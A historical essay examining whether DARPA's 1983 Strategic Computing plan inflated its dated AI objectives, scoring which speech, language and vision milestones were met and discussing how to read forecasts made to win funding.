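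Cooper's doubts may help explain why missile defense never became a fourth application. DARPA wanted its applications to be feasible, and in the spring of 1983 Cooper and Weinberger were discussing a missile defense that Cooper thought might be decades away. No known document gives this as the reason. But Cooper was willing to think in decades about missile defense in the same year that he pressed Kahn to say what computers would be able to see and understand by 1992.

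## Did the plan's authors believe their dates?

DARPA may have knowingly printed dates that were too early to get the money, which would have been strategic misrepresentation. It may have been sincerely overconfident about its own project, which is called optimism bias. Or it may have meant the dates as conditional targets, to be met only if the money arrived and the research went well.

Each explanation would leave different evidence behind:

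| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | Private estimates later than the published dates, or orders to bring dates forward |
| Optimism bias | The same confidence in private as in public, with most doubts coming from people outside the project |
| Conditional targets | Stated conditions, a way of revising the dates, and little surprise when one slipped |

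More than one explanation can be right, because several people produced the plan and they did not all think alike.

### The hedges in the plan

DARPA qualified its schedule in several places. On page 16 it wrote that "the plan will change" as the technology developed and that readers should see this as "a dynamic process." It said the plan reflected its best understanding at the time. It called the three military applications "initial," which left room to add or replace some, and it put off choosing which computer designs to develop at full scale. It also warned that the country was short of people trained in AI and chip design. DARPA left the budgets for 1987 and 1988 open and noted in an appendix that its timelines were not a closed PERT chart.

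The nine-page executive summary is much more confident in tone. DARPA wrote there that advances in vision, speech and language "provide easy ways for humans to interact with computers," as if these already existed. But its own list of objectives scheduled the first interfaces that could understand some commands for fiscal 1986. DARPA also promised that the needs of the military would "guarantee the leveraging of the key advances." Near the end, it mentioned "difficult challenges" but immediately added that it believed the goals were achievable.

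A busy member of Congress probably read only the summary, if that, or listened to Cooper. The text of the summary gives no year for any AI capability. In it, DARPA said only that it had set milestones and that the technology would emerge over the coming decade. A member who stopped there would have missed both the 1992 vision objective and the warning on page 16, and would have seen only one of the main hedges, the note about later budgets. So DARPA told members that a schedule existed, which was reassuring, and left the details to any staff who read further, rather than showing members impressive dates while hiding the qualifications.

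The hedges partly support reading the dates as conditional targets. The specialists' estimates assumed appropriate funding from the start, but DARPA did not say which dates would slip if Congress provided less. It also described the goals as achievable, which makes them predictions as well as targets.

DARPA later changed the program, as it had warned. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the goals changed "again and again" and that managers tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. These changes are weak evidence of what the writers intended in 1983, because new directors and tighter budgets could have forced changes on any plan.

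### Did anyone knowingly inflate the dates?

No known document contains a private estimate later than a published date, or an order to move a date earlier. Kahn's instruction not to promise the impossible suggests that the planners believed their dates. So does the October cut in the vocabulary target for noisy places, since someone who only wanted to impress Congress would have kept the larger number.

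Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, so they may have missed such a document. When they asked for e-mail, people usually laughed. Roland and Shiman believed that the program's veterans had been truthful but had not told them everything.

Cooper was clearly willing to win money with arguments he did not believe, which gives some reason to suspect that he did not believe the dates either. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to the historians. He said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. He had also defended missile defense in public while doubting it in private.

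In those cases, though, Cooper later revealed what he had really thought. He is not known to have said anything similar about the AI dates. He also had less basis for a private opinion on those dates, since AI was not his field and he had to rely on specialists to estimate when a computer might recognize a landmark.

Cooper called himself "a results kind of guy" who liked to see how things turned out before he died. When he handed over DARPA's missile-defense projects, he kept Strategic Computing, which suggests that he expected more from it than from them. He also had other reasons to keep it, since it was the most prominent program he had started, but he does not seem to have thought it was hopeless.

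### The critics who objected to the weapons

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote the best-known attack on the plan, on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group had grown out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto research center, where Lynn Conway worked before she joined DARPA. Their assessment appeared in Communications of the ACM in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later.

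The three critics objected to "strict developmental timetables" mainly as one way DARPA would steer researchers toward military goals. They did not say that any particular date was too early, and they wrote that they did not question the power of AI as a new technology.

Their main concern was reliability. They pointed out that American missile-warning systems regularly gave false alarms. The causes had included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip that put random numbers into a message about incoming missiles, and a training tape that an operator loaded on the wrong drive. Each time, people had enough time to use common sense and step in. DARPA now wanted computers to make more of the decisions in faster battles, where people would have less time to catch a mistake.

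Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that expert systems could not replace this human check, because common sense draws on experience that nobody can list in advance. Someone giving a friend directions does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tire. The friend will cope, but a program with no rule for the tree may do something absurd. They thought the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child.

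If the critics were right, later dates would not have helped. A computer could recognize 10,000 spoken words in 1992, on schedule, and still mistake a flock of geese for an attack. The critics would have opposed the program even if they had expected DARPA to meet every objective on time, so their article is poor evidence that informed people thought the dates were false.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman recalled that in the 1950s many people expected fully automatic translation soon, but it still did not exist when they wrote. They blamed such failed promises on naivete, "unwarranted optimism" and a habit of exaggerating in scientific proposals, so they thought that forecasters' honest error and salesmanship usually went together. They added that researchers who failed to give machines "understanding" tended to change what the word meant. DARPA's objectives left room for this because they promised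 programs that would "understand" text without saying how anyone would test them.

The critics also quoted a Los Angeles Times report of the 1984 Senate hearing on missile defense. When Biden began to ask what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The critics concluded that Cooper really believed computers could correct human judgment. That is possible, but he may only have been speaking sarcastically in an angry exchange.

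No direct reply from DARPA is known, and the agency may not have needed to reply. Roland and Shiman write that the group's opposition improved the program's reputation in the Pentagon. Like the critics, officers saw fighting machines in the plan, but the officers wanted them.

The closest a supporter came to answering the critics was Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in the same journal in July 1985, five months after their attack. Stefik judged the program basically sound but mentioned possible overscheduling and "problems of definition." An overscheduled program will probably miss some of its dates, and if its objectives are badly defined, people can argue over whether it has. Stefik was much friendlier to the program than the three critics, but he questioned its schedule more directly.

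### The "dark ages" panel

AI researchers discussed their worries that inflated expectations might end in disaster during a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in August 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion.

Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years. In it, Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll," Japan's project goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter." McDermott did not think it very likely, but he described a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He asked whether DARPA would keep expectations steady or make people in government and business too excited.

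Ron Ohlander, a DARPA program manager, was on the panel to answer him. He said that interest in AI within the government was healthy and that few "wild-eyed people" expected things beyond the state of the art. But he expected "a lot of failure." In about three years at the Navy's electronics command, he had looked at practically every project that involved computers, and all of them had had trouble. Some went over budget and others were late, but the Navy kept buying because enough of them worked. He expected AI to go the same way, with a few key successes sustaining interest.

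Ohlander's view makes sense for separate projects, but DARPA had interlocked its schedules. The vehicle needed a vision system, an expert system and a parallel computer at about the same time. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being ready, the chance of having all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If each had a 60 percent chance, it would be about 22 percent. A manager could honestly expect most of his projects to succeed and still have little reason to expect the vehicle on time.

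An audience member asked what DARPA had learned from the speech program Heilmeier had cut, now that it was funding speech again with high hopes. Ohlander took this as a question about politics. He said the agency had sacrificed the earlier program to newer interests, and he put the chances of that happening again at "nil," partly because Cooper was so enthusiastic. But Cooper was due to leave the agency within a year, and Ohlander did not say why the technology would do better this time.

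B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticized an assumption DARPA relied on. He thought people were looking at a few working programs and concluding that they only needed bigger and faster ones. He illustrated the attitude with the line "Let's run 30,000 rules." That was the size DARPA had set for its expert systems, though he did not mention the plan at that point.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do what he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and he now thought that even fifty might not be enough. He is not known to have supplied any of DARPA's dates, but his story shows that an expert could make a badly wrong ten-year forecast in good faith.

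### The Pentagon's own advisers

The outside panel that DeLauer had asked to study military uses of the new computers also disagreed about when those applications could arrive. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), the chairman, Joshua Lederberg, wrote that this was the members' main disagreement. Some worried that the forecasts would distort the Pentagon's purchasing decisions for the next ten years. The members could not settle their differences, so they put many of their views in separate signed appendices.

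The panel explained why a successful demonstration might be a poor guide to when a working system would be ready. It estimated that a laboratory program might need 100 rules and could take a day to respond, while a program for life-or-death decisions would need 10,000 rules and have to respond in a second. Faster computers would help with the response time, but someone still had to get the rules from human experts, which DARPA's calculations of computer speed did not cover. The panel warned that this work might cost more than everything else combined.

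The Defense Science Board panel called DARPA "absolutely right" to build the program around its three applications, but panel members could support the program without agreeing on its dates.

Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, both thought AI was less ready than DARPA claimed. According to Roland and Shiman, Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able." He feared that a generation of young scientists would waste its efforts on problems nobody was ready to solve. Both men had built large computer systems and neither came from the AI laboratories DARPA favored, so their doubts deserve extra weight. But their comments came out in December 1984, at the back of a mostly favorable report, after the program had been running for a year.

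### Who gained by keeping quiet?

The people best able to judge the dates often had the most to lose by criticizing them, because DARPA funded their laboratories. Michael Dertouzos of MIT said he had been one of those "sitting around the table" when the ideas for the program came together. Before Cooper, DARPA's director, visited MIT in October 1982, Dertouzos told his staff which of Cooper's visits to other laboratories had gone best and worst, so that they could make a good impression. Researchers who took such care to please Cooper were unlikely to tell Congress that his schedule was unrealistic.

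The Defense Science Board panel relied partly on the same community. The experts who briefed it included Dertouzos, Newell, Feigenbaum and a representative of Feigenbaum's company, Teknowledge. It also heard from military laboratories and large companies, so it did not depend only on people who hoped for DARPA contracts.

Another likely reason for the silence was that DARPA was spending new money, so few laboratories had lost funding to the program and so had a reason to look for mistakes in its claims. Roland and Shiman found that computer professionals welcomed the funding, doubted the claims, and mostly treated any exaggeration as DARPA's problem. These professionals worried more that the established laboratories would get all the money. At a 1985 conference, one participant called the program "already a success" because "we've got the money."

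Some researchers did speak out. Ornstein said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype," and he and the AI pioneer Terry Winograd warned that computers were too unreliable to control nuclear weapons. McDermott, Schank and Chandrasekaran voiced their concerns while a DARPA manager sat beside them, so researchers could evidently criticize inflated expectations in public. They also had a selfish reason to do so, because a backlash would have cost them their funding.

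None of the panelists said that any specific DARPA date was wrong. Some may have been protecting their grants, and others may have found the dates reasonable or the objectives too vague to dispute. These reasons are hard to tell apart, so the lack of public challenges does not show that experts agreed with the dates.

### What Kahn, Cooper and the technical staff probably believed

Kahn believed in the program but probably doubted that anyone could reliably predict when it would produce results. Roland and Shiman write that he suspected some lines of research would never lead to machine intelligence. In his May 1983 draft, which gave no years for AI, he explained one reason for caution. A programmer can divide ordinary arithmetic among many processors before a program starts, but a reasoning program creates new tasks as it runs, so the computer has to keep dividing the work.

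*ARPA and SCI*, a later review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the time was "not yet ripe" for many of the goals. If so, Kahn was wrong about how ready the main fields were, but he still seems to have been sincere. He probably saw the AI dates as targets that a well-funded program might meet, and let DARPA present them as more dependable than he thought they were to get that program.

Cooper probably expected the program to produce working systems and did not worry much about whether a given capability would arrive in 1990 or 1994. His milestones could serve their purpose with researchers and Congress even if they were inaccurate. He seems more likely to have been too optimistic than to have lied about the dates, mainly because there is no sign that he had later ones in mind. But he used other arguments that he did not believe, so his public confidence in the dates is poor evidence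 that he believed them.

Conway had to leave the AI dates to others. She was proud enough of the plan to have many copies bound in hard covers, which suggests she believed in the program, though not necessarily in its schedule. Ohlander expected many failures but still thought the effort worthwhile. He probably did not believe DARPA would meet all its dates, though he may have thought each one worth aiming for.

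We know least about the outside specialists, who were closest to the research and made the original estimates. If they set any dates too early, the most likely reason is honest overconfidence like Schank's, which their hopes for funding would have encouraged. Anyone who found their original replies to Kahn could check whether DARPA made any of the dates earlier when it combined them into one schedule.

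## Which dates were met, and does the pattern point to funding politics?

By the time Strategic Computing ended in 1993, its contractors had done well at speech, unevenly at language and badly at vision. DARPA worded many of the twelve dated objectives loosely, so the table below gives each one two scores. The generous score counts any working system that fits the wording. The strict score also requires the stated conditions, such as noise or an unfamiliar speaker, and enough accuracy to be useful. "Missed" means no known system met the objective before the program ended.

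| Objective | Closest known result | Generous score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1986: 100 words, one speaker, severe noise | Texas Instruments' 200-word system, on F-16s by 1987 | Met | Up to a year late |
| Speech, 1988: 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker | Carnegie Mellon's 1,000-word system for any speaker, 1987 | Met | Met |
| Speech, 1989: 200 words, any speaker, severe noise | The same Texas Instruments system | Met | Partly met |
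| Speech, 1992: 10,000 words, any speaker | DARPA tests with 20,000 words, November 1992 | Met | Partly met |
| Language, 1986: some commands and questions | IRUS, with 5,000 words, August 1986 | Met | Met |
| Language, 1988: text on one subject | PROTEUS, on reports of equipment failures, 1986 | Met | Partly met |
| Language, 1990: conversation about planning | JANUS, shown in the fall of 1987 | Partly met | Too vague to judge |
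| Language, 1993: analysis of streams of text | About half the facts found in a 1991 test | Partly met | Missed |
| Vision, 1986: simple terrain, crude objects | Road following in 1985, open country in 1987 | Met | About a year late |
| Vision, 1988: landmarks matched with a map | Cross-country driving with a digital map, 1987 | Partly met | Missed |
| Vision, 1990: landmarks in complex terrain | None known | Missed | Missed |
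| Vision, 1992: reconnaissance in changing surroundings | None; DARPA dropped the goal in 1987 | Missed | Missed |

On the generous reading, DARPA met seven objectives, partly met three and missed two. On the strict reading, it met only two on time and missed four. Speech did best and vision worst on both readings. Roland and Shiman got many of the results from DARPA and its contractors, so the results probably show the systems at their best.

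### Speech

Texas Instruments built a cockpit recognizer that could follow 200 words of connected speech, twice the vocabulary DARPA wanted for 1986, and by 1987 pilots were testing it on F-16 fighters. But Roland and Shiman give no error rate, and they don't say whether the system worked for any pilot or only for those it had been trained on. The pilot's associate needed only about fifty spoken commands, according to the Good Science Project.

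For quieter places, Carnegie Mellon had a system in January 1986 that recognized 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. This beat DARPA's 1988 deadline and exceeded its goal, which was only a system that adapted to its speaker.

Accounts differ on how fast the speech system ran. Roland and Shiman say it ran at ten times real time, which in speech research usually means that one second of speech takes ten seconds to process. The Good Science Project says it ran in real time, with more than 90 percent accuracy. The dated objective did not mention speed, although an officer using the system would notice the difference.

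Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system completed in 1988, showed how much the missing details in DARPA's wording mattered. On a test with 997 words, it got 96 percent right when a tight grammar limited which word could come next, 94 percent with a looser grammar, and 71 percent with no grammar. DARPA's "moderate" grammar for 1988 was presumably close to the looser one, so Sphinx supports counting that objective as met.

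The 10,000-word objective is harder to score. Roland and Shiman say that systems with that vocabulary were running by the end of the program and that speech recognition exceeded the plan's targets. In November 1992, two months after the deadline, DARPA tested recognizers on sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal. In one test with a 20,000-word vocabulary, even the best systems got more than one word in ten wrong. Recognizers reached the planned vocabulary size almost exactly on time, but the tests did not include the noise DARPA had specified. Newspaper sentences read aloud in a quiet room are easier to recognize than an officer's speech in a busy command center.

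Speech researchers did well largely because they had found a method that improved with more data and faster computers. DARPA divided spoken English into 48 sounds, plus silence. A statistical technique called a hidden Markov model then estimated which sequence of sounds had most probably produced a recording. Sound alone cannot distinguish "right" from "write," so the programs also counted which words tend to follow each other. Because "turn right" is more common than "turn write," they could choose the correct word without being given its meaning.

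### Language

DARPA met its first language objective in August 1986, about a month before the deadline at the end of September. It showed the Navy a program at Pacific Fleet headquarters that tracked which ships were ready for duty. Officers could question the program in English through IRUS, an interface built mainly by the computing company BBN. IRUS had a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including ships' names and naval terms. By 1987 the whole system could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

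The Good Science Project counts IRUS's 5,000 words as a speech vocabulary, but Roland and Shiman list IRUS under natural language. Interpreting a question is a different task from recognizing the sounds in it, so IRUS should not count toward the 10,000-word speech objective.

For written text, New York University and the Systems Development Corporation built PROTEUS, which successfully processed naval reports about broken air compressors in 1986. This fits the wording of DARPA's goal for 1988, "domain-specific text understanding," two years early. However, DARPA's own example was intelligence about air threats, which are less predictable than equipment failures.

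The Message Understanding Conferences, a series of public tests, give a better idea of how accurate such programs were. In the 1991 test, programs read news stories about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each attack, with details such as the attackers, victims and place. The best program overall found about half of the information it should have, and about 60 percent of what it reported was correct. In August 1993, a month before the last language objective fell due, the leading scores were still far below DARPA's target of 95 percent. That target also covered sorting and retrieving messages, which may be easier than filling in forms.

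Roland and Shiman are more positive, writing that language work exceeded the plan's milestones, including its error rates and vocabularies. Their own figures do not support this. DARPA estimated in 1983 that it would need a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and the largest vocabulary they report for IRUS is 5,000. Their claim that the program produced useful systems is better supported, since the Navy was using one every day.

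Some of the plan's objectives are worded too loosely to tell whether they were met. The 1990 objective, for example, was a planning assistant that converses with its user. BBN developed IRUS into JANUS, which was meant to cope with vague and confusing questions, and showed it working in an Army planning system in 1987. But DARPA never specified how much the computer had to contribute for an exchange to count as a conversation.

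### Vision

The autonomous vehicle first drove for DARPA officials in May 1985, at a test site near Denver run by its builder, the aerospace company Martin Marietta. It covered 1,016 meters of generally straight, paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometers an hour, slower than walking pace. It drove 870 meters, or 86 percent of the distance, under visual control, and the rules required at least 75 percent.

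That was still more than 800 times faster than the corridor rover behind DARPA's 1983 estimate. Martin Marietta achieved this without a computer 800 times as powerful, using an image processor that was already on the market and several single-board computers of the kind found in office machines. Most of the gain probably came from simplifying the task. The vehicle only had to find the two edges of a road, calculate the middle and steer along it.

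The vehicle got faster over the next two years. In November 1985 it drove on straight road at up to 10 kilometers an hour, took a sharp curve, stopped at an intersection and turned around, this time without being allowed to drive blind. In the summer of 1987, with software from Hughes, it chose its own route across open country from a digital map and steered around bushes, gullies and rocks. That November it reached 20 kilometers an hour on the road, averaged 14, and avoided plastic trash cans at up to 8. DARPA had imagined a scout that would cross rough country at up to 60 kilometers an hour.

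The cross-country run is the best evidence on whether the first two vision objectives were met. The vehicle handled simple terrain, about a year later than planned. It also used a map, but no account describes it recognizing a landmark and finding that landmark on the map, as DARPA wanted by 1988.

Even on roads, vision proved much harder than its developers had expected. The program could tell pavement from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement. In the fall, the glitter of low sun on polished pebbles in the road surface confused the system. The University of Maryland's first road-following method worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat and failed on hills. A third method handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled curves but ran too slowly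 on the vehicle's computers.

A faster computer would have made the fourth method work, but not the others. Speech researchers had a single statistical approach that kept improving with more data and computing power, but vision researchers had no equivalent. Roland and Shiman conclude that vision gained the least of all the AI fields from the increase in computing power.

### Would selling pressure alone produce this pattern?

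Technical difficulty explains the gap between the fields much better than a uniform shift in dates to please Congress. If DARPA had collected honest estimates and made them all earlier by the same number of years, the results should have been late by about the same amount in every field. Speech results were at most about a year late, and sometimes early, so any such shift was probably small and cannot explain why the later vision objectives were never met. A larger shift would fit the speech results only if the speech specialists' original estimates had been too cautious.

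The results partly match Kahn's 1982 ranking, which put vision last but language ahead of speech. DARPA dropped that ranking from the published schedule. Funding politics may therefore explain why fields of such different difficulty received similar dates, but not why their results differed.

The evidence is weak, however. The four objectives in each field build on one another, so a field that fails at the second will usually fail at the third and fourth. The twelve objectives are therefore closer to three observations than twelve. If the order of the three fields had been random, vision would have had a one-in-three chance of coming last.

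Expert systems are a fourth case. To reach its target of 30,000 rules, DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general tools that any application could use, but neither succeeded. By 1987 the head of research at Teknowledge was describing the program's goal as 10,000 rules or more, and in 1992 he made no prediction about speed. As with vision, general ability was the hard part, and expert systems built for one job, such as the Navy's ship-readiness program, did much better.

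This fourth case also makes the political explanation harder to dismiss. Expert systems had impressed Washington more than any other kind of AI, and the land vehicle became the program's showcase. Some of the program's most visible promises therefore depended on the two fields that fell furthest short. All three fields in the dated list served military applications, so having an application cannot by itself explain the differences between them, but the pressure on each may have been unequal.

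Clint Kelly, who ran DARPA's vehicle project, gave direct testimony about such pressure in vision. He and Ohlander had asked experienced vision researchers what schedule and milestones would be reasonable, and Kelly thought their answers were far too conservative. "I took those numbers," he told Roland and Shiman, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strenuously, and he settled for a compromise that they still considered too hard and he considered too easy.

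So at least one DARPA manager knowingly set milestones beyond what the specialists thought reasonable. His stated purpose was to push the research forward, not to win money, and he seems to have believed that the researchers could do better than they said. His case is therefore a poor example of strategic misrepresentation, but it weakens the idea that DARPA simply passed on its experts' estimates.

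Kelly's change was also too small to explain the result. It is unclear what he added 20 percent to. If he cut the time allowed by a fifth, the nine years given for reconnaissance had originally been about eleven, and the original date was 1994 or 1995 rather than 1992. In 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon still held that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road, let alone every outdoor scene, so the program would probably have missed the specialists' own dates too.

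### Did the missing money make the difference?

DARPA's dates depended on full funding, but only about three-quarters of the planned money arrived. Roland and Shiman's figures for fiscal 1984 to 1988 total roughly $456 million, against the $600 million in the plan. As a crude adjustment, nine years of planned work would take twelve at three-quarters of the funding, so a fair deadline for the 1992 objectives might be 1995.

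Speech hardly needs the three-year allowance. The allowance seems too small for vision, since Roland and Shiman found less optimism about the field in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s. A field only three years behind schedule does not usually look less promising after ten years of work.

The cuts also fell unevenly. Funding for AI research in fiscal 1986 dropped by only 8 percent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and DARPA's managers spread the loss equally across their projects, so it can't explain why speech succeeded and vision did not. The budget for new computer designs fell much further, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. That probably hurt vision more than speech, because vision needed the most computing, and the vehicle did not get all the parallel machines its builders expected. But faster machines would not have solved the vehicle's problem with dirt on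 the road.

DARPA's priorities also changed after Jacob Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987. He preferred to fund fields that already looked ready for rapid progress, and parallel computing soon received the largest share of the office's money. DARPA's later failures in AI are therefore weaker evidence against the original forecasts, though the speech recognition program kept its 10,000-word target throughout.

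### The tyranny of the demonstration

The promises also changed how people worked. DARPA had scheduled the vehicle's first public demonstration for November 1985, but late in 1984 it added the one in May. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may have wanted a success in time for the congressional budget hearings. Kelly invited reporters to watch the vehicle and issued news releases about it. The vehicle became so prominent that a failure would have hurt the whole program, a situation Roland and Shiman call "the tyranny of the demonstration."

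DARPA had expected university researchers to supply the vehicle's vision software, but most of them started too late. MIT did not receive its vision contract until August 1985, three months after the first demonstration. Martin Marietta had to buy what was already available, and it became reluctant to try anything that might fail in public. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, its team ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. Researchers also had trouble sending their programs to the company in Denver, because its computers used a different operating system and were not connected to the ARPANET.

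The milestones rewarded speed on a known road, so the engineers worked on that and neglected problems best studied at low speed, such as how to divide an image into separate objects. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialized for roads that the company couldn't test it in a parking lot. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following research at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos."

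The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the program "too much demo-driven." DARPA quietly gave up the milestones and turned the vehicle into a test platform for researchers, few of whom wanted it. The Army, the intended customer, had never shown much interest. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

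Public demonstrations did help in one way, by making people combine their separate inventions into a machine that had to work outdoors. The Good Science Project quotes Richard Van Atta, a historian of DARPA, who considered the vehicle one of the first practical tests of image-understanding techniques. Until then, he wrote, vision researchers had mostly been defining their terms.

Driving the vehicle exposed many problems that would have been hard to find any other way, such as by testing one program on stored pictures. By November 1985 it was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors, and it often behaved erratically. When engineers added a device to turn the camera on curves, the vehicle began to veer from side to side until it left the road. They fixed the software, but then the 40-pound camera stripped the device's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

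The pilot's associate produced similar lessons. In March 1988 Lockheed showed a version that could deal with a stuck fuel valve, revise a mission and advise a simulated pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The Good Science Project reports that by about 1991 it was clear the system would not reach a working cockpit. Two of the Air Force officers in charge still thought it had served its purpose, because building it had exposed gaps in the technology that researchers needed to fill.

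But DARPA could get these benefits without staged demonstrations. For the Navy's battle management system, it set up a test room near the operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. Programmers still had to make their software work together, but they did it for people who wanted to use it. Roland and Shiman consider this system the most successful of the original applications.

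Vision researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked under less pressure on their own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. They could try risky methods on it and let them fail. In its first tests it moved at only ten centimeters a second, too slow for a press demonstration. Navlab outlasted the Denver vehicle, and its successors were driving on highways in the 1990s. Yet the same group concluded in 1991 that no general vision system was in sight. The demonstrations probably took time and money from vision research, but the program would almost certainly have missed its 1992 objective even without them.

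## How should a forecast written to win money be read?

A member of Congress who read the plan in late 1983 could not know that the speech dates would mostly hold and the later vision dates would not. DARPA printed them in the same format and wanted money for all of them. The member could still use basic probability to estimate roughly how much a date in such a document should change anyone's mind.

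### An invented example

Suppose a research goal has a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of being met by a certain year, judging by how similar projects have gone. An expert then announces that researchers will meet it by that year. How much this should raise the estimate depends on how often the expert would make the same announcement even if the goal were out of reach.

An expert with nothing to gain might announce the date in 90 percent of feasible cases and 10 percent of infeasible ones. Of 100 such goals, 30 are feasible and 70 are not, so the expert announces dates for 27 feasible goals and 7 infeasible ones. Of those 34 announcements, 27 are right, so an announcement raises the chance of success from 30 to 79 percent.

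An expert who needs money for the project might announce the date just as often when it is feasible, but also announce it in 70 percent of the cases when it is not. Then 27 announcements are right and 49 are wrong, so the chance of success rises only to 27 in 76, or 36 percent.

A reader can start with the odds that a date is feasible before anyone announces it, here 3 to 7, and multiply them according to who announces it. The multiplier is how often the author announces feasible dates divided by how often the author announces infeasible ones. It is 9 for the disinterested expert and about 1.3 for the one seeking money, so a reader would need independent announcements from nine experts seeking money to become as confident as after one from a disinterested expert. The specialists behind DARPA's dates were not independent, because DARPA coordinated their answers.

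An author seeking money could announce 70 percent of the infeasible dates out of sincere overconfidence rather than dishonesty, and these figures would be the same. Congress could therefore have discounted DARPA's dates without deciding whether Cooper and Kahn believed them.

Two more invented cases are useful for comparison:

| Who announces the date | Announces if feasible | Announces if infeasible | Chance of success afterwards |
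|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Expert seeking money | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Disinterested outsider who knows little | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Anyone whose proposal must contain dates | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The last row may describe Strategic Computing. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that Congress made the program's funding depend on concrete objectives and milestones. Roland and Shiman describe a looser demand, with members telling Cooper privately that he would need a clear and forceful proposal. If Salisbury is right, DARPA would have supplied dates whatever its researchers thought. Congress could then have learned nothing from the existence of a date for vision, only from details such as how precisely DARPA had defined success.

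By the same arithmetic, a funding seeker's silence is informative. The expert who needs money stays silent about 3 of the 30 feasible goals and 21 of the 70 infeasible ones, so a goal the expert doesn't mention has a 3 in 24 chance of success, or about 13 percent. DARPA conceded that software for planning and reasoning was less developed than vision or speech, and it listed no dated objectives for that software. Yet the vehicle needed it to plan its own route, and the battle management system needed it to plan air strikes. A careful reader could have learned more from this omission than from several of the dates.

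### What transport planners admitted

The best evidence on how forecasters with a stake in the outcome behave comes from transport, where anyone can later compare the forecast with the actual cost. Between 1986 and 1990 the planning scholar Martin Wachs published several papers on US transit projects, based on interviews with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on them. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) recount in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that planners, engineers and economists told Wachs they had had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted it built.

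Wachs had few cases and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, but he suspected that the practice was "nearly universal" and went well beyond transport. His interviews remain valuable because people rarely confess to it. No one who worked on Strategic Computing has confessed to it about the AI dates. The closest is Clint Kelly's story of tightening the vision researchers' milestones, but he did that to push the researchers.

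Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl spent four years collecting data on 258 projects in 20 countries to see whether the pattern held for more than a handful. The projects were worth about $90 billion in total and were completed between 1927 and 1998. For each one, they compared the final construction cost with the estimate available when officials decided to build, after correcting for inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost above the estimate |
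|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. The researchers also found no sign that estimates had improved in 70 years.

They could include only projects with usable records, so the sample was not random. They think the true overruns are probably larger, since managers with embarrassing figures have a reason to keep them private. Swedish road projects, whose figures came from government auditors, had larger overruns than the sample's road projects as a whole, which supports this view.

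### Were the planners lying or mistaken?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue by elimination. If planners were making honest technical mistakes, their cost estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve with experience. Instead, the estimates were usually too low and did not improve. Sincere optimism could explain the low estimates, but the researchers find it hard to believe that a whole profession stayed naive for 70 years. The remaining explanations are self-interest and politics. Contractors, engineers and cities gain when a project goes ahead, and a low estimate helps it go ahead. The researchers conclude that the pattern is "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying."

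Elsewhere in the article they are more careful, saying that they have not proved lying to be the main cause and that proof would require asking many forecasters about their intentions, as Wachs did with a few.

The caution seems right, because their figures show the bias much more clearly than the motive. Honest optimism can last for decades if agencies keep hiring and promoting optimists. The people who learn from one overrun also may not estimate the next project, especially in a city building its first railway.

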